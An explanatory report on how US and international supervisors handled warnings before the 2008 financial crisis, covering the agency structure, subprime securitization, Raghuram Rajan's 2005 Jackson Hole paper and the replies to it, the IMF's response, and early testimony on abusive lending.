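# Warnings before the 2008 financial crisis and whether supervisors lost their understanding gradually or suddenly

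## Who supervised banks before 2008 and what it means to stop understanding them

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began in the American market for home loans. House prices rose steeply from 1998 to 2006, then fell across the country, and from 2007 borrowers defaulted in large numbers. Many of them had subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, usually at higher interest rates. Lenders made $37 billion of these loans in 1990 and $625 billion in 2005, according to *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff paper from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up. By then lenders were selling about three-quarters of their subprime loans to investors as securities, so the losses reached banks, insurers and funds that had never dealt with the borrowers.

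A supervisor is an official body, or one of its examiners, that inspects particular financial firms and can order them to change what they do. A regulator writes the rules, and many American agencies did both jobs before 2008. Economists, community groups and some officials had warned for years about mortgage lending and the financial instruments that bankers built from the loans, but most supervisors did not act on the warnings. One possible reason is that they no longer understood the firms they inspected. People who accept that explanation disagree about whether supervisors lost their understanding gradually or suddenly.

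### Who oversaw whom

In the United States, almost a dozen federal bodies shared bank supervision with the states, according to GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2009), a report from the audit office of Congress, and the arrangement had developed piece by piece over 150 years. Each bank chose its charter, the license under which it operated, and its supervisor depended on that choice. The counts below come from staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and date from the end of 2008 or 2009. They overlap because a holding company's assets include those of its banks.

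| Body | Firms it oversaw | Number and assets |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (the Fed) | Holding companies that own banks | 5,030; $15.1 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | State-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System | 862; $1.9 trillion |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks | 1,565; $8.3 trillion |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Other state-chartered banks | 5,116; $2.3 trillion |
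| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Thrifts, or savings and loan associations | 780; $1.1 trillion |
| OTS | Holding companies that own thrifts | 452; $5.5 trillion |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities firms; from 2004, five large investment banks as whole groups | |
| State authorities | State-chartered banks (with the Fed or FDIC), insurers, independent mortgage companies | |

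The Fed's Board of Governors in Washington set supervisory policy through a division of about 250 staff. The examiners worked for the 12 regional Reserve Banks, which employed roughly 2,500 people in supervision in 2005.

A large group answered to several of these bodies at once. At the end of 2009 Citigroup had $1.86 trillion of assets. The OCC supervised its national bank, with $1.16 trillion; the SEC supervised its securities firm, with $314 billion; and the Fed supervised the holding company and much of the rest. The Fed got some of its information about the subsidiaries secondhand. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 restricted its authority to examine or demand reports from subsidiaries that the SEC or state insurance authorities supervised, and required it to rely as far as possible on other supervisors' examinations of the banks. People in the trade called this "Fed-Lite". The Fed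 could still examine such a subsidiary directly if it had reasonable cause to believe that the subsidiary endangered the bank, but that was hard to show without already knowing a good deal about the subsidiary.

Large investment banks had even more choice. In 2004 the European Union required foreign financial groups to have a supervisor for the whole group, and the SEC created a voluntary program to provide one. All five major American investment banks chose it. The insurer AIG owned a thrift, which put the OTS in charge of supervising the group. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told Congress in 2010 that weak supervision of such groups had been the most serious gap before the crisis, though he had an interest in the matter because he was testifying about the Fed's own role in bank supervision. Critics of the whole arrangement said it let banks choose the most lenient supervisor and left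 gaps between agencies. Defenders answered that two supervisors were more likely than one to catch a problem at a complicated firm.

Some lenders had no federal supervisor. The Congressional Research Service (2009), which advises Congress, placed nonbank lenders outside the regulatory system and described hedge funds as largely unregulated. This gap mattered a great deal for subprime lending. Only the states regulated independent mortgage companies, which take no deposits and belong to no banking group. From 2004 to 2006, these companies made about 30 percent of all American mortgages but about half of the higher-priced ones.

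In Britain, by contrast, a single agency, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), came to supervise banks, insurers and securities firms. It took over bank supervision from the Bank of England in 1998, while the Bank kept a responsibility for the stability of the financial system as a whole. British banks ran into trouble too, which is a reason for caution about blaming the crisis entirely on the division of supervision among American agencies.

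### One loan, from the broker to the off-balance-sheet vehicle

Suppose a borrower with a poor credit record applied for a mortgage in early 2006, and a broker passed the application to New Century Financial, the country's second-largest subprime lender that year. A common product was the "2/28", a 30-year loan with a low fixed rate for two years and an adjustable rate afterwards. New Century did not plan to keep the loan. It earned fees from the borrower and sold its loans in bulk at a premium. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) gives the example of a $100 million portfolio that sells for $102 million. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at New Century, told investigators that a good loan had once been "one that pays" but became "one that could be sold" (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, *The Mortgage Machine*).

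No federal bank examiner had routine access to New Century's files. Even when a subprime lender was a nonbank subsidiary of a bank holding company, the Fed's policy, formally adopted by its Board in January 1998, was not to examine it routinely for compliance with consumer law. Federal officials did have data on mortgages, which most lenders in metropolitan areas had to report every year, and in 2002 the Fed added a requirement to report prices on the more expensive loans. Officials could learn from these data that high-priced lending was growing and in which neighborhoods, but not whether a borrower's income was real.

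New Century funded the loan by borrowing from a warehouse lender, often a bank, which held the mortgages as security until New Century sold them. The bank might advance $9 million against $10 million of mortgages. Its supervisor would have seen a short-term loan backed by collateral worth more than the loan, which looks safe as long as the collateral is worth its recorded value. When warehouse lenders lost confidence in that value in the first half of 2007, dozens of specialist mortgage companies failed.

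The next buyer was the arranger, typically an investment bank or the securities arm of a large bank. In a process called securitization, the arranger put thousands of loans into a trust, which sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims were divided into slices called tranches, and holders of the top tranche were paid first. Holders of the bottom tranche got whatever was left, so they took the first losses but could earn more in return. Rating agencies, which were paid by the arranger, gave the top tranches their highest grade, triple-A, because a great many borrowers would have to default before those tranches lost money.

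Much was public at this stage. The arranger filed a prospectus with the SEC that described the borrowers' credit scores, the size of the loans relative to the value of the homes, and the lender's standards. In the prospectus for a 2006 security made of New Century loans, Goldman Sachs disclosed that a substantial portion of the mortgages would probably be exceptions to New Century's own guidelines. But the SEC's job was to make sure investors got the facts, not to judge whether the loans were sound. Bank supervisors saw the same mortgages later, as triple-A securities on a bank's books, and the capital rules treated those securities as less risky than the loans. A bank that sold its mortgages and bought triple-A tranches could therefore hold less capital against losses.

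The lower tranches were harder to sell, so bankers created collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, to buy them. A CDO is a security made by pooling other debts, here the weaker tranches of many mortgage securities, and slicing the pool again. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* traces one example. An A-rated tranche of a Citigroup mortgage security went into a CDO named Kleros Real Estate Funding III, alongside junior tranches of other mortgage securities. Most of the bonds that Kleros III issued were rated triple-A, and at least half of its lower-rated tranches went into other CDOs. The ratings depended on the assumption that if one mortgage security went bad, another was unlikely to go bad at the same time. UBS, a Swiss bank, underwrote Kleros III, so a supervisor who wanted to follow the original loan this far would have needed help from a Swiss counterpart.

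Many investors then bought protection through credit default swaps, in which one party pays a regular premium and the other pays out if a particular borrower or security defaults. A swap works much like insurance, except that the buyer need not own the thing insured. AIG sold a great deal of this protection on CDOs. The parties made these contracts privately rather than on an exchange, and a 2000 law had exempted most of them from federal regulation. Supervisors therefore could not infer who bore a security's risk from who held it. A bank with a large CDO position might have passed the risk on, and a firm with no CDOs might be carrying it. In 2010, after the crisis, staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission still called it complicated to determine who had held the credit risk.

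Securities often ended up in a vehicle outside the bank's accounts. One such vehicle, the structured investment vehicle (SIV), was a legally separate fund, usually set up by a bank, that borrowed short-term to buy long-term securities and earned the difference in interest. An examiner could read an SIV's contracts and correctly conclude that the bank had no duty to cover its losses. But in 2007 Citigroup and Wachovia bought assets from their SIVs even though no contract required them to.

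No agency was responsible for following a loan along this whole route. The Fed came closest, because it considered containing risk to the financial system as a whole one of its core duties (Golub, Kaya and Reay 2015, *What Were They Thinking?*).

### Awareness, understanding, power and action

Arguments about the supervisors often confuse knowledge, understanding, power and action, though a supervisor can have any of the first three without acting. For example, a supervisor may know that a bank has sponsored a structured investment vehicle (SIV). It understands that fact if it sees that the bank will probably rescue the SIV to protect its own name, and so bears the risk whatever the contract says. It has power if it has the legal authority to make the bank hold capital against that risk, and it acts when it orders the bank to do so.

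The Fed had power over mortgage lending that it largely left unused. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 instructed the Board to prohibit unfair or deceptive mortgage practices, and rules under the act could bind every lender, including companies like New Century that no federal examiner visited. The Board widened the rules in 2001. Its economists' data suggested that the act's special protections would then cover up to 38 percent of subprime first mortgages, but they covered about 1 percent of subprime loans, probably in part because lenders adjusted their terms to avoid them. The Board did not issue a rule meant to cover virtually all subprime lending until July 2008. Under Fed-Lite, by contrast, an official could understand a danger in a securities subsidiary but lack the authority to deal with it.

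The two best-known judgments on the supervisors explain their failure differently. In its final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable, that warnings went unheeded, and that regulators "at least suspected" that the mortgages would not perform as advertised. On that reading, officials had most of the understanding they needed and failed to act. Golub and colleagues, who read the Fed's internal transcripts and research from before the crisis, found that officials were aware of subprime lending and the new instruments but seldom discussed them and showed little concern. That looks more like officials knowing the facts without understanding what they meant. Inaction alone cannot settle which reading is right, because a supervisor might issue no enforcement order either from failing to see the problem or from hesitating to act on it.

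In this report, supervisors have lost their understanding of a firm when they can no longer judge how much risk it runs without relying on the firm's own account, regardless of what they do next. Every examiner relies on a firm's books to some degree, so the test is whether the examiner could check them and reach a different answer. From the 1990s, American supervisors shifted toward examining banks' own risk controls instead of their individual assets, which made such checks rarer. "Loss" also implies earlier understanding, which supervisors may never have had of some products, such as CDOs made of subprime tranches. In such cases, the decay consisted of firms changing faster than their supervisors learned.

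### Onset, detectability and recognition

Three dates matter: onset, when supervisors' understanding began to decay; detectability, when someone who looked for evidence of the decay could first have found it; and recognition, when officials acknowledged the decay.

Supervisors can stop understanding a bank years before they recognize that they have, and "gradually or suddenly" can have a different answer for each event. Understanding might be lost through a slow accumulation of small changes, such as a new product, a lighter style of examination or a subsidiary that nobody visited, with no single day on which an examiner stopped understanding. Recognition might still take only a week, if a bank's losses arrive where its supervisor had seen no risk. Someone who dates the loss of understanding by what officials admitted will therefore find a sudden collapse, rather than the long decline they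 would find by tracing changes in banks and in supervision.

The date of detectability is the hardest of the three to establish. The Goldman Sachs prospectus was available in 2006 and reads like a warning today, but it was one of a great many filings, and readers now know which ones to look for. Evidence counts toward this date only if a supervisor could have recognized its meaning at the time, without knowing that a crisis followed. The date also separates two kinds of failure. A long interval between onset and detectability would mean that the decay was hard to see, while a long interval between detectability and recognition would mean that officials did not take in the available evidence.

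### Timeline, 1994 to 2009

- **1994:** Congress passes the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act.
- **October 1997:** The Fed sets out its risk-focused framework for supervising large, complex institutions.
- **January 1998:** The Fed formalizes its policy on consumer examinations of nonbank subsidiaries.
- **September 1998:** The Fed brokers the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund.
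- **March 1999:** Federal bank regulators issue joint guidance on subprime lending.
- **November 1999:** The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act becomes law.
- **December 2000:** The Commodity Futures Modernization Act becomes law.
- **December 2001:** The Fed widens its rules on high-cost mortgages.
- **2004:** The SEC begins its program for investment bank groups.
- **June 2005:** The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, holds a special discussion of housing.
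- **August 2005:** The economist Raghuram Rajan presents a paper on financial risk at Jackson Hole, Wyoming.
- **2006:** US house prices begin to fall.
- **September 2006:** Federal regulators issue guidance on nontraditional mortgages.
- **April 2, 2007:** New Century files for bankruptcy, as a legal primer on Mondaq (2007) records.
- **September 2007:** Depositors run on Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank.
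- **March 2008:** JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy the investment bank Bear Stearns.
- **July 2008:** The Fed issues its rule on higher-priced mortgages.
- **September 2008:** The government takes control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac; the investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy; the Fed lends to AIG.
- **September 2009:** The Fed extends consumer supervision to nonbank subsidiaries of bank holding companies.

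## Raghuram Rajan's 2005 paper and how officials answered it

On August 27, 2005, Raghuram Rajan presented a paper at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's yearly symposium for central bankers and economists in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Rajan was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world economy. The organizers had devoted that year's meeting to the record of Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire after 18 years as the Fed's chairman. George Kahn, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, reported that participants universally praised Greenspan. Rajan had co-written a book in 2003 that argued at length for free financial markets, according to *With Us or Against Us* (2009), a blog's reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

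Rajan's *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005) accepts that thirty years of change in finance had left the world much better off. People could borrow more cheaply, and lenders could spread their risks among many more investors. But Rajan worried about how investors paid the people who now managed their money.

### From bankers' salaries to hidden tail risk

In the 1950s and 1960s, Rajan wrote, bank managers earned a largely fixed salary and faced little competition. They gained almost nothing when a risk succeeded, and a risk that failed might set off a run by depositors. Bankers were therefore extremely conservative, which kept deposits safe but gave customers little choice. By 2005 households had moved much of their savings into mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and hedge funds (lightly regulated investment pools for wealthy people and institutions). Investors had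 to reward the managers of these funds for results, or the managers would have had little reason to search for good investments.

Fund managers gained more from good returns than they lost from bad ones. A typical hedge fund manager collected 1 percent of the fund's assets each year, plus 20 percent of any return above a minimum that was often zero, and did not pay back a share of the losses. Mutual fund managers had a milder version of this arrangement, because their pay grew with the size of the fund. Rajan reproduced a result from the economists Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison showing that funds that beat the market attracted a great deal of new money the following year, while funds that lagged lost much less than the winners gained. Economists call such pay "convex" in returns because it curves upward on a graph. A manager paid this way can expect to earn more by gambling than by earning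 the same average return steadily.

Investors also judged managers against their peers, since a high return might reflect only a rising market. In Rajan's view, this gave managers a reason to take risks that investors could not see, because the extra return would look like skill. Tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, is the easiest kind to hide because it produces steady income in almost every reporting period. Peer comparison also encouraged managers to herd, or buy what their rivals were buying. A manager who loses money along with everyone else usually keeps the job, but one who bets against an overpriced market may lose clients before prices fall.

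Rajan gave examples of hidden tail risk. In 1994 several American money market funds, which investors regarded as riskless, nearly lost some of their customers' principal. They had raised their returns with risky derivatives, and the Fed then increased interest rates quickly. Another example was hedge funds that traded on small price differences between bonds. From 1990 to 1997 their worst average monthly loss was 2.58 percent, but they lost 6.45 percent in September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, and another 6.09 percent in October.

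Herding and tail risk were more dangerous together. When managers crowd into the same assets, they push prices away from what the assets are worth, and the eventual fall in prices is the rare event that many of them have bet against. Low interest rates made both problems worse. An insurer that has promised customers a fixed return may buy riskier bonds if safe ones don't pay enough to cover it. A hedge fund manager earns little when safe returns are low, and can borrow cheaply to enlarge a bet.

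### The banks' part

Rajan thought banks would add to a boom rather than restrain it. They could sell ordinary risks such as mortgages to investors, so they had an incentive to originate more of whatever investors wanted, including risky "interest-only" home loans. But buyers wanted the bank to keep part of the risk, typically the first losses, as a sign of confidence in the loans. Banks therefore replaced simple risks with complicated and volatile ones.

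Rajan compared this account with three sets of data. For listed American banks from 1981 to 2003, he predicted each year's earnings from the previous year's and measured how far the actual figure differed from the prediction. In the paper he says that this volatility had not fallen, and in his speech, *The Greenspan Era* (2005), he says that it had risen. His second measure, distance to default, is roughly the number of standard deviations by which the value of a bank's assets would have to drop before they no longer covered its debts. It had stayed level or fallen in a number of rich countries, even though banks held more capital than before. Third, investors were paying less than they once had for a dollar of bank earnings, relative to what they paid for a dollar of other large American companies' earnings. If bank earnings were going to grow as fast as those of the other companies, this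 meant that investors saw banks as increasingly risky.

These figures support the modest claim that banks had not become safer. They could not reveal a build-up of tail risk, which by Rajan's own argument does not show up in earnings until the loss occurs. Distance to default has a similar weakness, because analysts usually calculate it from share prices, and shareholders may not know about the risk either.

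A footnote in Rajan's paper cites 2002 research by Donald Morgan on how often the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's disagreed about the same bank's bonds. Their disagreements had increased markedly since 1986 and were more pronounced for banks than for other industries. Rating agencies are not supervisors, who can demand to see a bank's books, but this was published evidence, well before the crisis, that banks had become harder for outsiders to understand over many years.

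Rajan's argument ended with liquidity, the ability to sell assets or borrow quickly without taking a large loss. In 1998, frightened investors moved money into banks, which lent it to companies that could no longer borrow in the markets. This worked because investors trusted the banks. Rajan warned that next time the banks might have losses of their own, and that they would also need liquid markets to hedge their complicated products. If nobody knew where the losses were, banks might stop lending to one another, which could cause a "full blown financial crisis".

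### Five clean years

At Jackson Hole, Rajan illustrated tail risk with the example of a manager who sells guarantees against default. The manager collects premiums, seems to outperform other managers without taking extra risk, and one day has to pay out. Some invented numbers show how little an overseer can learn from such a manager's record.

Suppose the manager insures $100 million of debt for 1 percent a year, or $1 million. The borrower has a 1.5 percent chance of defaulting each year, and a default would cost $80 million. The expected loss is 1.5 percent of $80 million, or $1.2 million a year, so the trade loses an average of $200,000 a year. But the chance of five years without a default is 0.985⁵, or about 93 percent. A manager who keeps 20 percent of the profits earns $200,000 in each year without a default, and loses only future income if there is one. The manager's expected pay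 is therefore $197,000 a year, although the investors lose money on average.

Now imagine an overseer who sees only the results. The overseer thinks it equally likely that this is the reckless manager just described or a careful one, whose borrower has only a 0.5 percent yearly chance of default. For the careful manager the same premium is a good bargain, and the chance of five clean years is 97.5 percent. After five clean years, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the manager is careful:

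0.975 ÷ (0.975 + 0.927) ≈ 0.51

The overseer began at 50 percent and has reached 51. Getting to 90 percent from the record alone would take about 218 clean years.

An overseer watching many managers could judge them better by combining their records, provided their risks were separate. If 100 such reckless managers each insured a different, unrelated borrower, about seven would suffer a default within five years, and the overseer could compare the losses with the premiums. But if the managers herded and all insured the same borrower, the overseer would have a 93 percent chance of seeing no losses in five years and a 7 percent chance of seeing all 100 managers hit at once.

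An overseer who can judge the borrower independently can estimate the risk, compare it with the premium and object on the first day, before any default. But an overseer who has lost this ability receives the same clean reports as one who has kept it, so years of calm will not expose the loss. Rajan described a similar decay among investors. While investors distrust company accounts, financial institutions employ forensic accountants to check them. As confidence grows, the institutions let the accountants go, and when a scandal breaks they cannot tell good firms from bad. He did not apply the idea to supervisors, but it describes how a skill can fade slowly and people can discover the loss suddenly.

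### What Rajan proposed

Rajan doubted that the usual tools, capital requirements and disclosure, would be enough. Capital requirements limit the risk that one institution can take, but a bank in a boom can raise more capital or sell its loans to unsupervised firms. The requirements, as regulators applied them, also did little to limit tail risk. Disclosure helps when a firm's holdings are simple and stable, but much less when the firm trades all day.

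He suggested that supervisors require small banks that kept their loans to lend less relative to a home's value after a long rise in house prices, or caution them about interest-only lending. Large trading firms were harder to supervise because judging their risk directly would require knowing every position and the firm's trading strategy, information that would be prohibitively expensive to collect and soon out of date. He thought it more useful to examine a firm's risk management and models, and to require stress tests, which estimate how much a portfolio would lose in a severe downturn or another shock. This was close to the risk-focused supervision that the Fed had already adopted. Rajan warned that financial firms were hiding risks, but he accepted that supervisors of the most complicated firms would have to rely largely on the firms' own models.

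Rajan also wanted to extend supervision to hedge funds. Few were large enough to endanger the system alone, but many funds making the same trade might. He argued that central banks should avoid abrupt changes in interest rates and that supervisors should be especially vigilant when rates were low.

Rajan's most distinctive proposal was that managers invest part of their pay in the assets they managed. In the speech, he suggested that they invest perhaps 10 percent and leave it there until a year after they quit. The paper leaves the percentage open and proposes that they hold the investment for several years, under standards set by the industry. He admitted that managers might become too cautious, or make private trades to cancel out their exposure. The partners of Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, had owned large stakes in the fund.

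Another weakness, in the insurance example, is that a manager who sells guarantees for five years and waits one more year for the money has a 91 percent chance of collecting all of it. In January 2008 Rajan returned to the idea of deferring bonuses, and the economist H. Peyton Young answered him in a letter to the editor, *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency* (Young 2008). Young agreed that managers could produce "apparent" excess returns from hidden tail risks and collect their pay before the fund collapsed. As the title indicates, he wanted investors to see more of what the managers were doing.

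### The replies from Kohn, Shin and Summers

Donald Kohn, a member of the Fed's Board of Governors, had commented on a draft of the paper and gave a formal reply at the symposium. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) described what he called the "Greenspan doctrine". According to this doctrine, new financial instruments let institutions spread their risks and choose them more precisely, which made them and the wider financial system more resilient. In his view, markets could overshoot, but private firms were generally good at protecting themselves. Government regulation could weaken that protection by leading people to expect more safety than officials could deliver, so it needed to be clearly better than what firms would do on their own.

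Kohn then made a distinction that Rajan's argument has to meet. Some investors may take greater risks than before without making the whole system more fragile, provided that the risks end up with people who can bear the losses. The evidence appeared to be on his side. Output and inflation in rich countries had varied much less over the previous twenty years. From 2001 to 2003 share prices fell by unusually large amounts and more borrowers defaulted, yet lenders kept lending. And the rich country whose financial troubles had done the most damage in the previous fifteen years was Japan, which had kept the old system of bank lending. (Kohn accused Rajan of nostalgia for that system, although Rajan had written that he did not want to go back to it.)

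Kohn was also unpersuaded by the argument about pay. He argued that most asset managers worked for large institutions that expected to be in business for a long time and would not want employees to endanger their reputations for a quick gain. Those institutions could design pay accordingly. He added that regulating pay might backfire. In 1993 Congress had changed the tax treatment of executive pay, which encouraged companies to use stock options, and many people blamed those options for some of the corporate scandals that followed. Kohn did concede that investors might be complacent and might overestimate the ability of central banks to rescue them.

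On the evidence available in August 2005, Kohn had the stronger case because he could point to two decades of good results. Rajan had a plausible mechanism and some data suggesting that banks were no safer. But a seller of disaster insurance would usually have a record like the one Kohn cited. Rajan had also anticipated Kohn's point about 2001 to 2003, noting that a fall in share prices might do less harm than a shock to credit. Kohn also cited option prices, which implied that traders expected markets to stay calm, but traders might well have expected calm even if the danger lay in rare, severe events.

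Kohn's claim about pay was different because supervisors could have checked it before a crisis. They could have asked several large firms for their pay contracts and seen whether traders had to return their bonuses when a position later lost money. Kohn presented the claim as an expectation about how firms would behave, and it rested on the same trust in firms' self-interest that Greenspan partly gave up in testimony to Congress in October 2008.

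Another economist at the symposium, Hyun Song Shin, described how a system could become unstable without anyone behaving badly. The Economist's *The wobble factor* (2007) recounts his example of London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000, shook violently under the crowd, and then closed for 18 months. When the bridge swayed slightly, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance. Because they were all responding to the same movement, they began to step together, which made the bridge sway more. An engineer who assumed that everyone walked independently would have thought this almost impossible.

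Falling prices can have the same effect in a market. They force some investors to sell, which pushes prices lower and forces others to sell. Shin's comparison strengthened Rajan's case because it didn't depend on greed or concealment. It also raised a difficulty for supervisors who examined firms one at a time, since they could find nothing wrong with any single firm and still miss the danger created by many firms reacting to the same falling prices.

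The sharpest criticism came from Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who was then president of Harvard. He called the paper's premise "slightly Luddite" and compared finance with transport. People now depend on trains and aircraft, he argued, and a crash can be far worse than any accident on foot, yet travel has improved enormously and hardly anyone would go back to walking. This is a good answer to someone who wants to abolish modern finance, but Rajan did not want that. The comparison is less convincing on systemic risk, because one aircraft crash does not normally cause others, and investigators learn from each one. Rajan feared that financial firms would all fail together, and too rarely for anyone to learn from experience.

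Rajan got some support from the audience. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Fed, agreed that fund managers' pay was a problem, because they could become immensely rich if their bets succeeded and still draw a salary if the bets failed.

### How the warning compares with the crisis

Several passages in Rajan's paper closely resemble what happened in 2007 and 2008. He worried about insurers that sold protection against default, as AIG was doing. He expected banks to protect their reputations by honoring commitments they could legally have escaped, as Citigroup did when it bought assets from its SIVs. He noted that credit ratings might mislead investors in CDOs. Banks did become reluctant to lend to one another in August 2007, partly because they could not tell which of them held the losses. In the speech he also expressed concern about high house prices around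 the world.

Rajan's paper never discusses subprime lending, and it gives more attention to fund managers and to "hot money" in developing countries than to the large banks and investment banks where the worst failures came. Rajan also shared some of the confidence he was questioning. He reasoned in a footnote that lenders who regularly sold pools of loans would stay honest to protect their reputations, and that they would monitor borrowers because they kept the first losses. But New Century sold its loans in bulk and made its money on the sale. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS retained risk outside the first-loss portion, and took some of their largest losses on the top-rated tranches of CDOs, which were supposed to be the safest.

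Rajan named no firm and gave no date. He wrote that the chance of a catastrophic meltdown was greater than before but "still small", and in his speech he described financial markets as "in extremely healthy shape". He also said that nobody would know whether his worries were serious "until the system has been tested". An official could reasonably have concluded that no evidence could yet confirm his theory, and this was largely true of the size of the danger. But supervisors could have tested some parts of the argument without waiting for a crisis, by finding out who was selling default protection, how much they had sold and whether they could pay. Rajan himself called for more data, and his paper gave supervisors good reasons in 2005 to look for hidden risks.

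### What the IMF did with the argument

The IMF assesses governments' economic policies, including how they oversee their financial systems, and warns them about dangers, but it does not supervise banks. Rajan was its chief economist, so it should have been the institution most likely to take up his argument. It put his speech on its website, and its magazine, Finance & Development, printed a version in September 2005. A reader disputed the article that December in the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* (2005).

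*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), a report by the IMF's internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, found that Rajan's concerns influenced neither the IMF's work program nor its main publications. In April 2006, eight months after Jackson Hole, the IMF argued in those publications that a weaker housing market would probably do limited damage to the financial system, because few mortgage borrowers had defaulted in the past and lenders had sold many of the loans as securities. The IMF was making the same mistake as the overseer in the insurance example, who takes a clean record as evidence of low risk.

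The most common explanation staff gave the evaluators was that colleagues had considered Rajan's scenario improbable because they saw financial markets as inherently stable. Others said that some people at the IMF had objected to Rajan taking the lead on financial matters. The evaluators concluded that it was unclear whose job it was to follow up.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also found that IMF economists tended to share the same assumptions, and several senior staff said that expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Staff felt uncomfortable challenging American and British officials, who had better access to banking data and employed many highly qualified economists, so the IMF relied heavily on the judgment of national authorities. US authorities were themselves relying more and more on banks' own risk controls, so an IMF economist who accepted their assurances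 was partly accepting the banks' assessments of their own risks.

Many people inside the IMF had doubts. In spring 2005, before Rajan's speech, a member of its executive board said that the staff's favorable assessment "merely describes the calm before the storm". In 2006 most of the staff who reviewed the IMF's main report on financial stability were unconvinced by its conclusion that innovation was making banks more resilient, as were the IMF's top managers and many board members. Yet the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the public message remained optimistic until October 2007. Hindsight made such remarks easier for the evaluators to find and makes them seem more impressive. But the IMF's own records contained these doubts before the crisis, so it is hard to argue that nobody there could have seen a problem.

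Missing data was not the main obstacle either. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial firms might lose as much as $1 trillion, and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office noted that staff made this estimate without access to any more data than before. In their formal response, IMF staff (2011) defended their record on the United States and Britain, saying they had pointed out many of the weaknesses that later mattered but had misjudged how important those weaknesses were to the system as a whole.

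## Reports of bad subprime lending from 1998 to 2007 and what regulators did

By the time Rajan spoke at Jackson Hole, people who dealt with subprime borrowers had been describing abuses to officials in Washington for years. Most of them were legal-aid lawyers, community advocates and state prosecutors. They had read the loan papers and met people who were losing their homes, though they seldom talked about the balance sheets of large banks.

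### Early witnesses in Congress

In 1998 William Brennan, who ran the Home Defense Program at the Atlanta Legal Aid Society, told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that subprime lending was a "house of cards" that might tumble, with heavy losses for the lenders' shareholders. This was a narrower prediction than the collapse of 2008, which the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, later credited him with foreseeing. It soon came true. Russia's default in August 1998 scared investors away from subprime securities, and over the next two years many of the largest subprime lenders went bankrupt, closed or sold themselves to stronger firms, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounted. But the banking system survived and subprime lending recovered, so officials had some reason to think that the damage from bad loans would stay small.

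Other witnesses discussed what happened to the loans after lenders sold them. Jodie Bernstein, head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the same committee that high profits on mortgage securities were leading Wall Street to tolerate questionable lending. She wanted Congress to hold the firms that bundled the loans and the investors who bought them responsible for the original lender's abuses. In May 2000 Cathy Lesser Mansfield, a law professor, told a House committee about one securitized pool in which almost 28 percent of the loans were delinquent or in foreclosure after about a year and a half. She had chosen the pool as her most frightening example, so it proves little about the rest. But the economy was booming at the time, and Representative Ken Bentsen of Texas pointed out that a downturn could produce far more defaults and threaten the banking system.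 In 2001 Irv Ackelsberg, a legal-aid lawyer from Philadelphia, told senators that the ultimate consumer of these loans was "my retirement fund, your retirement fund".

Congress passed no legislation against abusive subprime lending. In 2000 Representative John LaFalce proposed a ban on lending without regard to the borrower's ability to repay, and in 2002 Senator Paul Sarbanes introduced another bill against abusive high-cost loans. Neither bill got a committee vote. Mortgage bankers and brokers had increased their political contributions from $4.2 million in the 1998 election cycle to more than $8.4 million in the 2000 cycle. Wright Andrews, a leading lobbyist for subprime lenders, said that the industry could have blocked both bills but hardly needed to.

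### What HOEPA covered

The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 (HOEPA) already let the Fed write rules for every mortgage lender. But the Fed relied mainly on the act's more detailed protections, which applied only to loans with very high interest rates or fees.

Those protections covered a loan if its annual rate was more than 10 percentage points above the yield on a comparable Treasury security, or if its fees exceeded $400 or 8 percent of the amount borrowed, whichever was greater. The lender then had to warn borrowers, three days before closing, that they could lose the house if they defaulted. It also had to consider whether the borrower could repay, and it could not use certain terms, such as a balloon payment (a large lump sum due at the end) on a loan of less than five years. Loans to buy a home were exempt because Congress had been thinking of elderly people who borrowed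 against homes they already owned.

Few loans qualified because the act's rate trigger was above typical subprime rates. Suppose the Treasury security yields 6 percent and a borrower with good credit pays 8 percent for a mortgage. Subprime borrowers in 2000 typically paid about 1 to 6 points more than borrowers with good credit, so their loans would cost between 9 and 14 percent. The rate trigger would be 16 percent, so an ordinary subprime loan would come under the act only if its fees were high.

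The Fed held its first hearings on the act in 1997. Lenders admitted that some abuses existed but suggested that securitization would limit them, because a lender that sold its loans had to promise the buyers that it had checked borrowers' ability to repay. The Fed and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) passed this reassurance on to Congress in a joint report in July 1998, an early case of officials taking lenders' description of their own controls as evidence about the loans. Many of the lenders' promises to loan buyers later turned out to be worthless.

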